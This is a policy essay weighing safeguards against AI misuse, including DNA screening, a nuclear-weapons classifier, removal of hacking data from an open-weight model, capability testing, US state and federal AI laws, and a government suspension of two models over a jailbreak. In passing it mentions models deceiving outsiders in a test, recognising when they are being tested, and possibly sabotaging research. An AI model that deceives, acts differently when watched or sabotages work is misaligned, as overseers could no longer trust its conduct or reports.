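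These gaps are serious because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which companies didn't screen would succeed every time. Sentinel therefore also wants governments and companies to avoid disclosing enough information to identify lax suppliers.

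Even so, screening looks like good value. Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis in which each £1 spent on compulsory screening brings £3.50 in security benefits. Screening would still be worth its cost if the benefits were a third as large. The benefits come from preventing pandemics, toxin releases and similar incidents, so the estimate depends heavily on how likely those incidents are.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons

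Some of the knowledge needed to recognise work on a nuclear weapon is secret, so an AI company can't build a good filter for such work on its own. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, began testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top-secret environment.

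Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a filter that Anthropic and the NNSA began work on after a year of testing. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

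The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still make no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use almost every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless, so the test is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

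Anthropic's nuclear classifier raised some false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic cleared these conversations with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying to misuse Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. Catching them is better evidence that the classifier works than its results on invented prompts, although a real weapons scientist would probably be more discreet than the testers were.

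Building the classifier probably required specialists' time more than anything else. Anthropic initially ran it on only part of its traffic. The company planned to share the approach with others through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so a second company could get similar protection with much less work, as long as the NNSA had staff to help.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

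A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but it can try to keep a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot tried this with hacking before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in a general collection of training text and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding exercises.

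Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the security material on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and a compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version trained with the security material succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, and the released version, trained without it, succeeded in 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded in 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

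Removing the data therefore took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It did double the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would hinder an attack that needs several exploits to succeed. With three independent exploits, the chance of success would fall from 74% to 53%. But attackers who want a free model could instead use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scores 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

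Moonshot's stated aim is the modest one of not releasing weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Comparison with closed models is a weak standard, because they come with monitoring that a downloaded copy lacks.

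It is hard to say how much the removal weakened the model's other skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on long coding tasks rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2%. The model still improved at coding, but only a comparison with a version without the removal would show how much coding skill it lost. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own neglected software, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably less useful to these defenders too.

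A developer has to remove the data before or during training, or else repeat the affected stages. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on security material later, which would presumably restore some of the skill.

### Testing for one danger at a time

Capability tests help a developer or government decide which other safeguards to adopt, but they don't prevent harm directly. Most tests cover a single hazard because the tasks and expertise required differ so much between hazards.

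In July 2026 AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated an attack on a company network as a long series of increasingly difficult steps. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the best open-weight model at hacking in June, had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it a way in.

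That helps a company decide how urgently to fix its network, but it doesn't show whether K3 could help make a pathogen. The agencies would have needed biologists and different tasks to test that. They also had little time, because Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. If testers find a serious danger that late, a government can do little except warn the likely victims or persuade the developer to withhold the weights.

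Test results can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can let a model compute for longer on each problem, build better software around it, or combine it with secret data that the testers didn't have. The Chinese state-backed group that misused Claude in 2025, for example, had built a complex system around it. The paper suggests testing what an attacker with given resources could get from a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of what the model can do. This is more realistic, but testers have to define the attacker separately for each hazard, because a criminal gang and a weapons laboratory have very different resources.

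### What "wasted" means

If a hazard never appears, people may call the safeguard against it a waste of money. How much was actually wasted depends on the safeguard's other uses.

Some safeguards built for a single hazard bring no benefit because the hazard never appears. The NNSA's list of warning signs has hardly any use if nobody ever tries to develop a nuclear weapon with Claude. If criminals never make much use of open-weight models, Moonshot will have withheld help from defenders for no benefit. Such cases are hard to identify with confidence, though. A DNA supplier that never receives an order for smallpox DNA may have wasted its money on screening, or the screening may have deterred someone from trying.

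In other cases the developer can reuse the methods or staff. The nuclear project showed how a company and a secretive agency can test a classifier without exchanging their data, which could help with other hazards where governments hold secret knowledge. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* cites the classifier as a past project with the Energy Department that the company hopes to build on. The software that finds hacking material in training data could presumably find virology papers too. Such savings can change a decision. In the worked example, a specific safeguard cost 8. If 3 of that also went towards the next safeguard, the break-even probability would fall from 0.13 to 0.08.

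The remaining possibility is that the safeguard pays for itself anyway. The last two rows of the table are safeguards of this kind.

| Safeguard | Main cost | When work has to start | What is left if no AI-enabled attack comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Review of flagged orders | Years ahead | Protection against misuse without AI |
| Nuclear classifier | Weapons specialists' time | Over a year ahead | Testing method, working relationship |
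| Removal of hacking data | Weaker help for defenders | Before or during training | Software for filtering data |
| Tests for one hazard | Experts, realistic tasks | Before release | Test environments, trained staff |
| Pandemic defences | Vaccine research, spare hospital capacity | Years ahead | Protection against natural outbreaks |
| Proofs of software security | Computing, expert checking | Before attackers find the flaws | Fewer ordinary break-ins and crashes |

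### Defences that pay anyway

Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other pandemic defences, which help whether an outbreak is natural or man-made. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on the security risks of combining biology with AI and other technologies, takes a similar view of disease monitoring. It uses Covid-19, which had nothing to do with AI, as a stress test of existing American systems.

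Natural pandemics alone can justify a great deal of spending. Hovde and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 cost the American economy trillions of dollars. If a natural pandemic costing $2 trillion came once every 50 years, the average cost would be $40 billion a year. A programme costing $1 billion a year would then break even if it reduced the damage by 2.5%, before counting any protection against an attack.

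That argument covers only defences that work against many diseases. A factory that can switch quickly between vaccines will be useful in the next natural pandemic, but a stockpile of vaccine against one engineered strain probably won't. Britain's influenza plan was also too narrow, because it was designed for one disease.

Secure software is a similar case because criminals attack software every day. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that programmers reuse). Such a proof establishes that a program cannot fail in a particular way, and a simple checking program verifies every step. These proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Anthropic's article, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, notes that proving the seL4 operating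 system kernel correct took 20 person-years.

Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof. Those fixes protect users from ordinary criminals and accidents even if no AI-enabled attack ever comes. A proof also rules out every flaw of one kind at once, whereas the maintainers who received Glasswing's reports have to fix flaws one by one. But each proof is narrow. The one for a library used with RISC-V chips shows only that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. An attacker could still exploit a different kind of mistake, or a program that uses the library in another way.

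Pandemic defences protect against disease and software proofs protect against hacking, so each is specific to one hazard. The best of them are probably still no-regret in the strict sense, which shows that a narrow safeguard isn't necessarily a risky investment. General safeguards, such as SL5 security, can also turn out to be expensive mistakes.

### Lists that change

Developers also have to guess which hazards they will still be tracking when a safeguard is ready. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its *Preparedness Framework* and left it to other policies, such as its usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added a related hazard, harmful manipulation, to its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

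We can't tell from either change whether the danger had grown or shrunk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company revised a policy because of new evidence or because the old version was inconvenient.

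Most of the companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. Their policies focus on familiar hazards, such as weapons and hacking, and include little on how staff would notice a new one. If an unlisted hazard appeared first, companies would have no specific safeguard against it and would probably notice it late. This is a good reason to keep part of the budget for general safeguards, even when the case for a particular filter is convincing.

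### Why buy something you may regret

Some hazards still justify specific safeguards, even though the effort may be wasted. General safeguards can miss misuse because people who watch for every kind may not know enough to recognise a particular one. Anthropic, for example, had logs and reviewers but needed the NNSA to tell it what work on a nuclear weapon looks like.

Weight security, monitoring and staged access also all fail if an attacker has a copy of a capable model. DNA screening still works, because the supplier receives the same order whether the buyer consulted a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Screening therefore provides protection in this case that more spending on the other three safeguards would not.

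A specific safeguard is also easier to justify when the possible loss is larger. In the worked example, each hazard would cause a loss of 100. If a biological attack would cause a loss of 1,000 instead, the general safeguard would still leave 750. A specific safeguard that removed 60% of the remainder would save 450 for a cost of 8, so it would be worth buying even if the chance of an attack were only about 2%. A developer can reasonably buy such a safeguard while expecting never to need it, as people do with fire insurance.

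Some specific safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, also take a very long time to put in place. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from chemicals (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, and in 2009 five large suppliers formed a consortium and agreed on how to screen orders (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022). Yet in June 2026, scientists and former White House officials were still calling for compulsory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The American policy takes full effect only in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

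Engineers can't have caused most of that delay, since screening software existed by the mid-2000s. A frightened government could probably act much faster. But even after the American government decided on the policy, it gave itself about 11 months to phase it in, and the agency that has to test the software may not get enough money to do it on time.

### Why wait

People who prefer to wait for evidence can point out that safeguards often get better and cheaper. DNA suppliers can now use free screening tools, and Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run within a year. A company that waits may also avoid choosing a safeguard against the wrong threat. For example, a tool that compares orders with known pathogens might miss a dangerous sequence designed by AI, so early buyers may have to pay twice.

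Specific safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Scientists lose time when a supplier questions a legitimate order, and biologists lose access to a useful model. These burdens begin immediately, even though the benefit may never come. The money spent on such safeguards could instead pay for vaccines or hospital staff, which would be useful in the meantime.

Developers may also get a clear warning in time to build a safeguard. The test of Kimi K3 gave companies a fairly concrete idea of what attackers could soon do with a free model, and closed models usually reach a given level of hacking skill months before open-weight ones. A developer that watches these results could delay some hacking defences until the results show a need for them.

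This argument is weaker for hazards where warnings are less dependable. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and the later gains that Goemans and colleagues describe could take it past a danger level after it has passed the test. Evidence from real attacks is more convincing, but with a pandemic the first such evidence could be millions of deaths. Anyone who proposes to wait should therefore say in advance which result would end the wait and whether there would still be time to act on it.

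### What would settle it

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about each safeguard. The most important is whether people could finish it after a credible warning but before serious harm. If so, waiting to build it is usually sensible. Otherwise, the decision depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of the spending they could recover, and whether another safeguard already blocks the same route to harm.

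DNA screening is worth doing. It takes years to arrange, it covers routes that controls on the model can't reach, and it protects against attackers who never use AI. The case for the nuclear classifier is weaker, because anyone building a bomb also needs nuclear material, which governments already guard. But Anthropic and the NNSA have done much of the slow work, so other developers should probably adopt it. Evidence that it flags many innocent users would weaken the case for adoption.

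There is a stronger case for delaying a persuasion filter. Companies disagree about whether to track the hazard, and harmless persuasion, from advertising to sermons, is everywhere. A developer could run inexpensive tests now and postpone the filter until the tests show an effect that ordinary political advertising doesn't have. The tests are worth paying for even if the results are unremarkable, because waiting produces useful evidence only if someone is measuring.

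Removing dangerous training data is the hardest safeguard to judge. Nobody can do it to a model whose weights are already public, which is a strong reason to act early, but Moonshot found only a small effect. Hacking may be especially difficult to remove because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous might be easier to leave out. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison as Moonshot. If they included biology and reported how much retraining it takes to restore the skill, they would know before the next set of weights is released whether removal is worthwhile.

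## Which obligations to impose before the hazard is known

A company can often quickly drop a safeguard it regrets, as Anthropic did when it reversed its hidden restriction on AI research within 48 hours. A mistaken law may take much longer to undo. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, according to LawAI, a research institute for AI law, so a bad federal rule could easily stay in force after the models that prompted it are out of use. This is a good reason to write few detailed rules before anyone knows which hazard will come first. Some duties still have to start early, because an agency can't learn from unreported incidents and a company can't build a secure data centre in the weeks after a warning.

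### Three groups of duties

Lawmakers can sort most legal duties by asking whether each would be useful whichever hazard appeared, and whether companies could comply in time if it began only after a warning.

A legislature can impose a duty on every frontier developer (a company that trains the most advanced models) now if the duty is inexpensive and useful against several hazards. Publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and maintaining basic security all meet both conditions. For example, an office that receives incident reports can use much the same form for an incident involving a pathogen as for one involving a runaway AI agent.

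High security and large-scale monitoring also help against several hazards, but they cost a lot to run before anyone needs them. A law could instead require developers to be ready to put them in place. For example, a developer might have to show every year that it could bring the security of its weights up to SL4 within six months of an order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even developing the option of protecting some weights against states could take years.

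Governments also have to prepare, and the steps CSET proposes for them put no new duty on companies. It wants American agencies to share intelligence about attackers with AI companies and to keep testing models against classified data on weapons. It also wants the Department of Homeland Security to lead preparations for AI emergencies.

The remaining duties should wait for evidence of a particular hazard. A rule about which virology questions a model may answer, or who may use a model that is good at hacking, needs a definition of harm that officials can't get right in advance. It also burdens legitimate users from the first day.

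DNA screening helps against only one hazard, which suggests waiting until that hazard is known, but it took decades to arrange. If the possible harm is large enough, a duty with such a long lead time should start early, because the lead time matters more than the number of hazards the duty covers.

### Four measures, sorted

California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with a close copy, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework. The European Union relies mainly on its Code of Practice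 for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| When it should apply | Duty | What the four measures and related EU law provide |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Safety plan | Both states: large developers publish one. EU code: a more detailed one, sometimes sent to the regulator |
| Now | Incident reports | California: within 15 days. New York: within 72 hours |
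| Now | Risk from models used inside the company | Both states: a confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Now | Whistleblower protection | California: some staff. EU law: people who report breaches of the AI Act |
| Now | Basic security for weights | Both states: companies describe their own practices, with no minimum |
| Ready now, used later | High security, monitoring capacity | No specific duty in the American measures |
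| Ready now, used later | Government staff and tests | Federal order: more cybersecurity hiring, a classified test of hacking ability |
| On evidence of a hazard | Stronger safeguards | Both states: companies follow thresholds they set themselves |
| On evidence of a hazard | Early access for the government | Federal order: voluntary, for models that are very good at hacking |

Lawmakers have mostly started with the cheap, general duties, as the sorting recommends. They have done much less about readiness.

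### What California and New York ask for

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a plan that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and secures unreleased weights. It then has to follow the plan and publish a justification within 30 days if it makes an important change, which is useful whichever hazard the change concerns.

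New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, but only 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The largest developers will therefore probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The incident rules have a serious gap. Both laws count a theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a company that caught a spy copying its best model would not have to report it under this rule until someone was hurt. The laws probably don't cover what Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test either, because the definition covers deception aimed at the developer, and the model deceived outsiders and harmed nobody.

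Incident reports should supply the evidence that triggers hazard-specific duties. If companies have to report only after someone has been hurt, that evidence will come too late for the hazards where waiting is most dangerous. Legislators could also require companies to report near misses, including every theft of model weights. Companies would then file more reports, many about minor events, but the same office could handle them.

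The laws also cover less than they appear to. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition would exclude election interference, as well as attacks on hospitals by a criminal gang that closely directed the model. Requiring developers to describe briefly how their staff look for unlisted dangers would take little effort and address a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' policies.

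Fixed thresholds can go out of date too. LawAI's example is SB 1047, an earlier California bill that covered only models costing over $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, California would have needed another law to correct the figure. Under SB 53, a state department must recommend updated definitions every year, though it can't adopt them itself. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

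Neither state sets a minimum level of security. A company has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, but that protection could be weak. Both states could easily add a legal minimum of SL2, which is probably worth having in any case.

### Private reports and whistleblowers

Disclosure under the EU code is more detailed than under the American state laws. LawAI describes two documents, a framework that records how a company reduces risk and a report on how each model complies with that framework. Companies send some of this material to the European AI Office instead of publishing it. This lets them include details that would help a competitor or an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the material. LawAI recommends both public and private disclosure, and thinks detailed private reports should go to a national government, since American states generally lack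 the means to handle them securely.

Whistleblowers matter most when a danger involves no breach of law. LawAI thinks a company could probably have legally released a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the public without warning. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" them. An engineer on another team who noticed the danger would have to rely on the state's general protection for people who report violations of law. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. European protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but it generally excludes dangers that involve no breach of EU law.

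Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who tell the appropriate American agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. This duty is a good candidate to impose now because it doesn't require a list of hazards, and the main burden on companies would be an occasional unfounded lawsuit.

### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

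The June order instead starts from one specific capability, hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

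This counts as a hazard-specific measure with a trigger set by the government. It has an advantage over the state laws because every developer faces the same threshold. But it covers only hacking. If the first serious danger is biological, the process would not detect it.

Secrecy weakens the framework further, because a company that doesn't know roughly where the threshold lies can't have its safeguards ready when a model crosses it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that it was still refusing to release information in November. There is still reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could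 otherwise train models to pass.

The order's least controversial parts concern the government's own preparations. The order set a 30-day deadline for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the results and prioritise patches. Open-source maintainers who receive thousands of AI-generated reports need this help whether or not a major attack comes.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

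Ten days after the order, the government acted without a prepared rule. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, three days after Fable 5 became available to the public.

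The Commerce Department had used export controls (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

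Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because they separate users by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order also cut off defenders. A rule written in advance could have let the government demand a fix for the affected function and, if that failed, suspend the public version while vetted defenders kept using theirs.

The government's haste is easier to defend. Officials had learned of a possible weakness in a very capable model days after its release. They could reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't judge whether it was, because the government never published its evidence.

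The directive also changed how other companies treated requests that were supposed to be voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government approved a wider release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, as does *What Should Be Done* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive had more to do with the government's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude than with fear of the model. That is speculation, but people are likely to speculate about motives when the government has published no test for using such a power.

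Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. An automatic expiry date would also help. If the June suspension had been set to lapse after a week unless officials showed a judge their evidence, the government could have acted just as quickly but would have had to justify extending it.

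### Building capacity and holding back rules

Winter and Bullock's LawAI essay, *Radical Optionality*, came out in April 2026, two months before these events. They start from the possibility that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems could do, and governments would need years to build the capacity to oversee them. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should gather information and hire experts now, but wait to impose substantive rules until those rules are clearly needed.

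Most of their proposals match the duties that would be imposed now under the sorting: reporting, publication of safety plans, whistleblower protection and independent audits. They also want voluntary security standards and better-funded government testing. Bullock (2026), a shorter restatement of the argument, notes that Britain's AISI receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

The approach is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of helping with a change this large. At those odds, a single programme costing $1 billion breaks even if success would be worth $20 billion. But nearly any AI policy passes that test, so it doesn't help a government choose between policies. Qualified people are also harder to find than money, and an expert writing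 security standards can't test models at the same time.

Keeping options open can also mean leaving existing laws alone. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. LawAI opposed the ban because Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones and would have found it hard to reverse the decision, which made deregulation the high-regret choice.

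### Whether the burden is negligible

Winter and Bullock write that their measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". Their best example is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which by their account would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes when the government consulted them but didn't object to the basic idea.

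The email costs little because the companies have already run the tests it describes. A developer that hadn't run them would need staff to do so, write the reports and check them with lawyers. If this took ten people at $500,000 each, the total of $5 million would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line in the state laws, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Calling the cost "negligible" is fair for the larger company but a slight exaggeration for the smaller one.

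Reporting to several governments doesn't have to multiply a developer's work. New York changed its law to align with California's, and both states can let a developer meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule. However, New York makes large developers pay the running costs of its new office, whereas LawAI expects taxpayers to pay for preparation.

Other measures could impose a much heavier burden. LawAI concedes that audits are more burdensome than reports, and a review that delays a release could be more burdensome still. A 30-day wait would use up roughly a third of the three-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, unless the developer was still doing its own tests during the wait. The no-regret claim therefore holds for most reporting and for whistleblower protection, less clearly for audits, and not for reviews that delay a release.

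### Overreach, legitimacy and concentrated power

Some critics worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will find more reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock take this seriously but reply that collecting reports and hiring experts give officials few powers they could abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies.

The events of June support both sides. The government overreached with an old power before it had built much new capacity, so keeping agencies weak did not prevent overreach. But OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch, and officials responded by asking it to limit the release. Knowing the plans gave them a chance to intervene, even though no law required the company to wait.

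The objection about democratic legitimacy is that voters have less influence over an agency than over a legislature, even though an agency can update a definition faster. LawAI would limit how much authority legislatures hand over, but it also argues that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic emergency measures with little public debate. That is plausible, so a legislature could reasonably decide which kinds of duty an agency may impose and leave the agency to update technical thresholds.

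Winter and Bullock take the danger of concentrated power seriously enough to limit their own plan. They leave out any expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They would also restrict officials to AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. But they rely partly on White House oversight to prevent abuse, which would do little to stop abuse by the White House itself.

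A government also needs emergency legal authority to contain a deployed model, since containing it could be decisive in some crises. If the law provides no suitable power, officials will probably use an unsuitable one, as they did in June. A narrow, time-limited power with quick court review seems safer than leaving them to improvise, though it would still depend on courts being willing to use that review.

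### Leaving it to the market

Supporters of "permissionless innovation" would rely on existing laws and voluntary standards, and they can point to real failures of early regulation. LawAI itself cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. LawAI also accepts that rules on nuclear energy arguably did great harm by keeping a clean source of power expensive.

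But competition can weaken voluntary limits. CSET points out that a company may feel pressure to release a model above its own risk threshold because a rival is about to release a similar one. Lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful, but only up to what they can pay. If a pandemic cost $2 trillion, a developer worth $500 billion could cover at most a quarter of the damage. Bullock considers strict liability and compulsory insurance compatible with radical optionality. They would narrow this gap, but no insurer is likely to cover the whole sum.

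Another possibility is to let each company choose among competing private regulators, which would set and check its safety rules and might adapt faster than an agency could. LawAI notes that the leading proposals still need a competent public office to license these regulators, so a government that wants this system would have to hire many of the same experts first.

### Precaution

The strictest form of the precautionary principle would forbid a new model until its developer proved it safe. LawAI rejects this because it ignores the harm regulation can do, and because research would continue in authoritarian states. Some scholars reply that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as nuclear war, so the stakes could be equally large on both sides.

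That reply is stronger against a general ban than against precaution about particular irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. A government could reasonably demand more evidence of safety before a company publishes the weights of a model near a dangerous threshold than before it offers the same model through its own servers. The rule would apply only to developers within that government's jurisdiction, and several of the best open-weight models come from China.

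The EU's version of the precautionary principle is milder. It requires regulators to weigh the downsides of regulating against the downsides of failing to regulate, and LawAI thinks it could be compatible with radical optionality.

### If-then rules and who sets the "if"

If-then rules are the natural legal form for duties that should wait for evidence. California and New York already have a version of them, which requires a developer to define its own thresholds and then follow its plan. The weakness is that two companies can define danger differently. Suppose one company requires strong safeguards once a model gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen, and another only once a model helps experts to design a new one. If both companies had models that could do the first but not the second, only the first company would have to pay for safeguards. The law would also penalise that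 company if it broke its stricter promise, so both companies have a reason to promise less.

A common threshold would solve this problem. CSET suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation become the authoritative source of guidance on thresholds. The federal order shows that the government can set a common threshold for hacking. The government could publish the general level of skill that meets the threshold while keeping the test secret, and do the same for biology.

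The rule should also say how quickly a company must be able to comply, so that work on safeguards starts before a model reaches the threshold. The rule could apply whenever a company can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which is how several companies handled biological risk in 2025.

### Putting the duties elsewhere

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to absorb harm. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

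For a legislator, this suggests looking beyond AI developers. Rules for DNA suppliers, software companies and hospitals work even when an attacker uses a stolen or open-weight model, and many of them also protect against ordinary crime and disease. But they shift much of the cost to organisations that didn't create the danger, and small hospitals will need public money to comply. Controls inside AI companies are still needed, because a misaligned model there might sabotage research long before anyone outside notices.

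### Enforcing security standards

High security is the hardest duty to leave to companies, because SL4 and SL5 protect other people more than they protect profits. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), examines seven systems for enforcing security in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that these systems need a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and penalties that work. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied.

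They then compared three possible systems for AI with a fourth option, self-regulation with government help.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Companies that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
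| Industry certification | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since no such system exists for AI yet. The strongest option would need a new law and a new institute within the Commerce Department. The institute's inspectors would visit companies, government hackers would test their defences, and the institute could suspend a developer's operations. Only this approach is likely to defend every high-risk developer against foreign states, but mistakes in its rules would affect all those developers.

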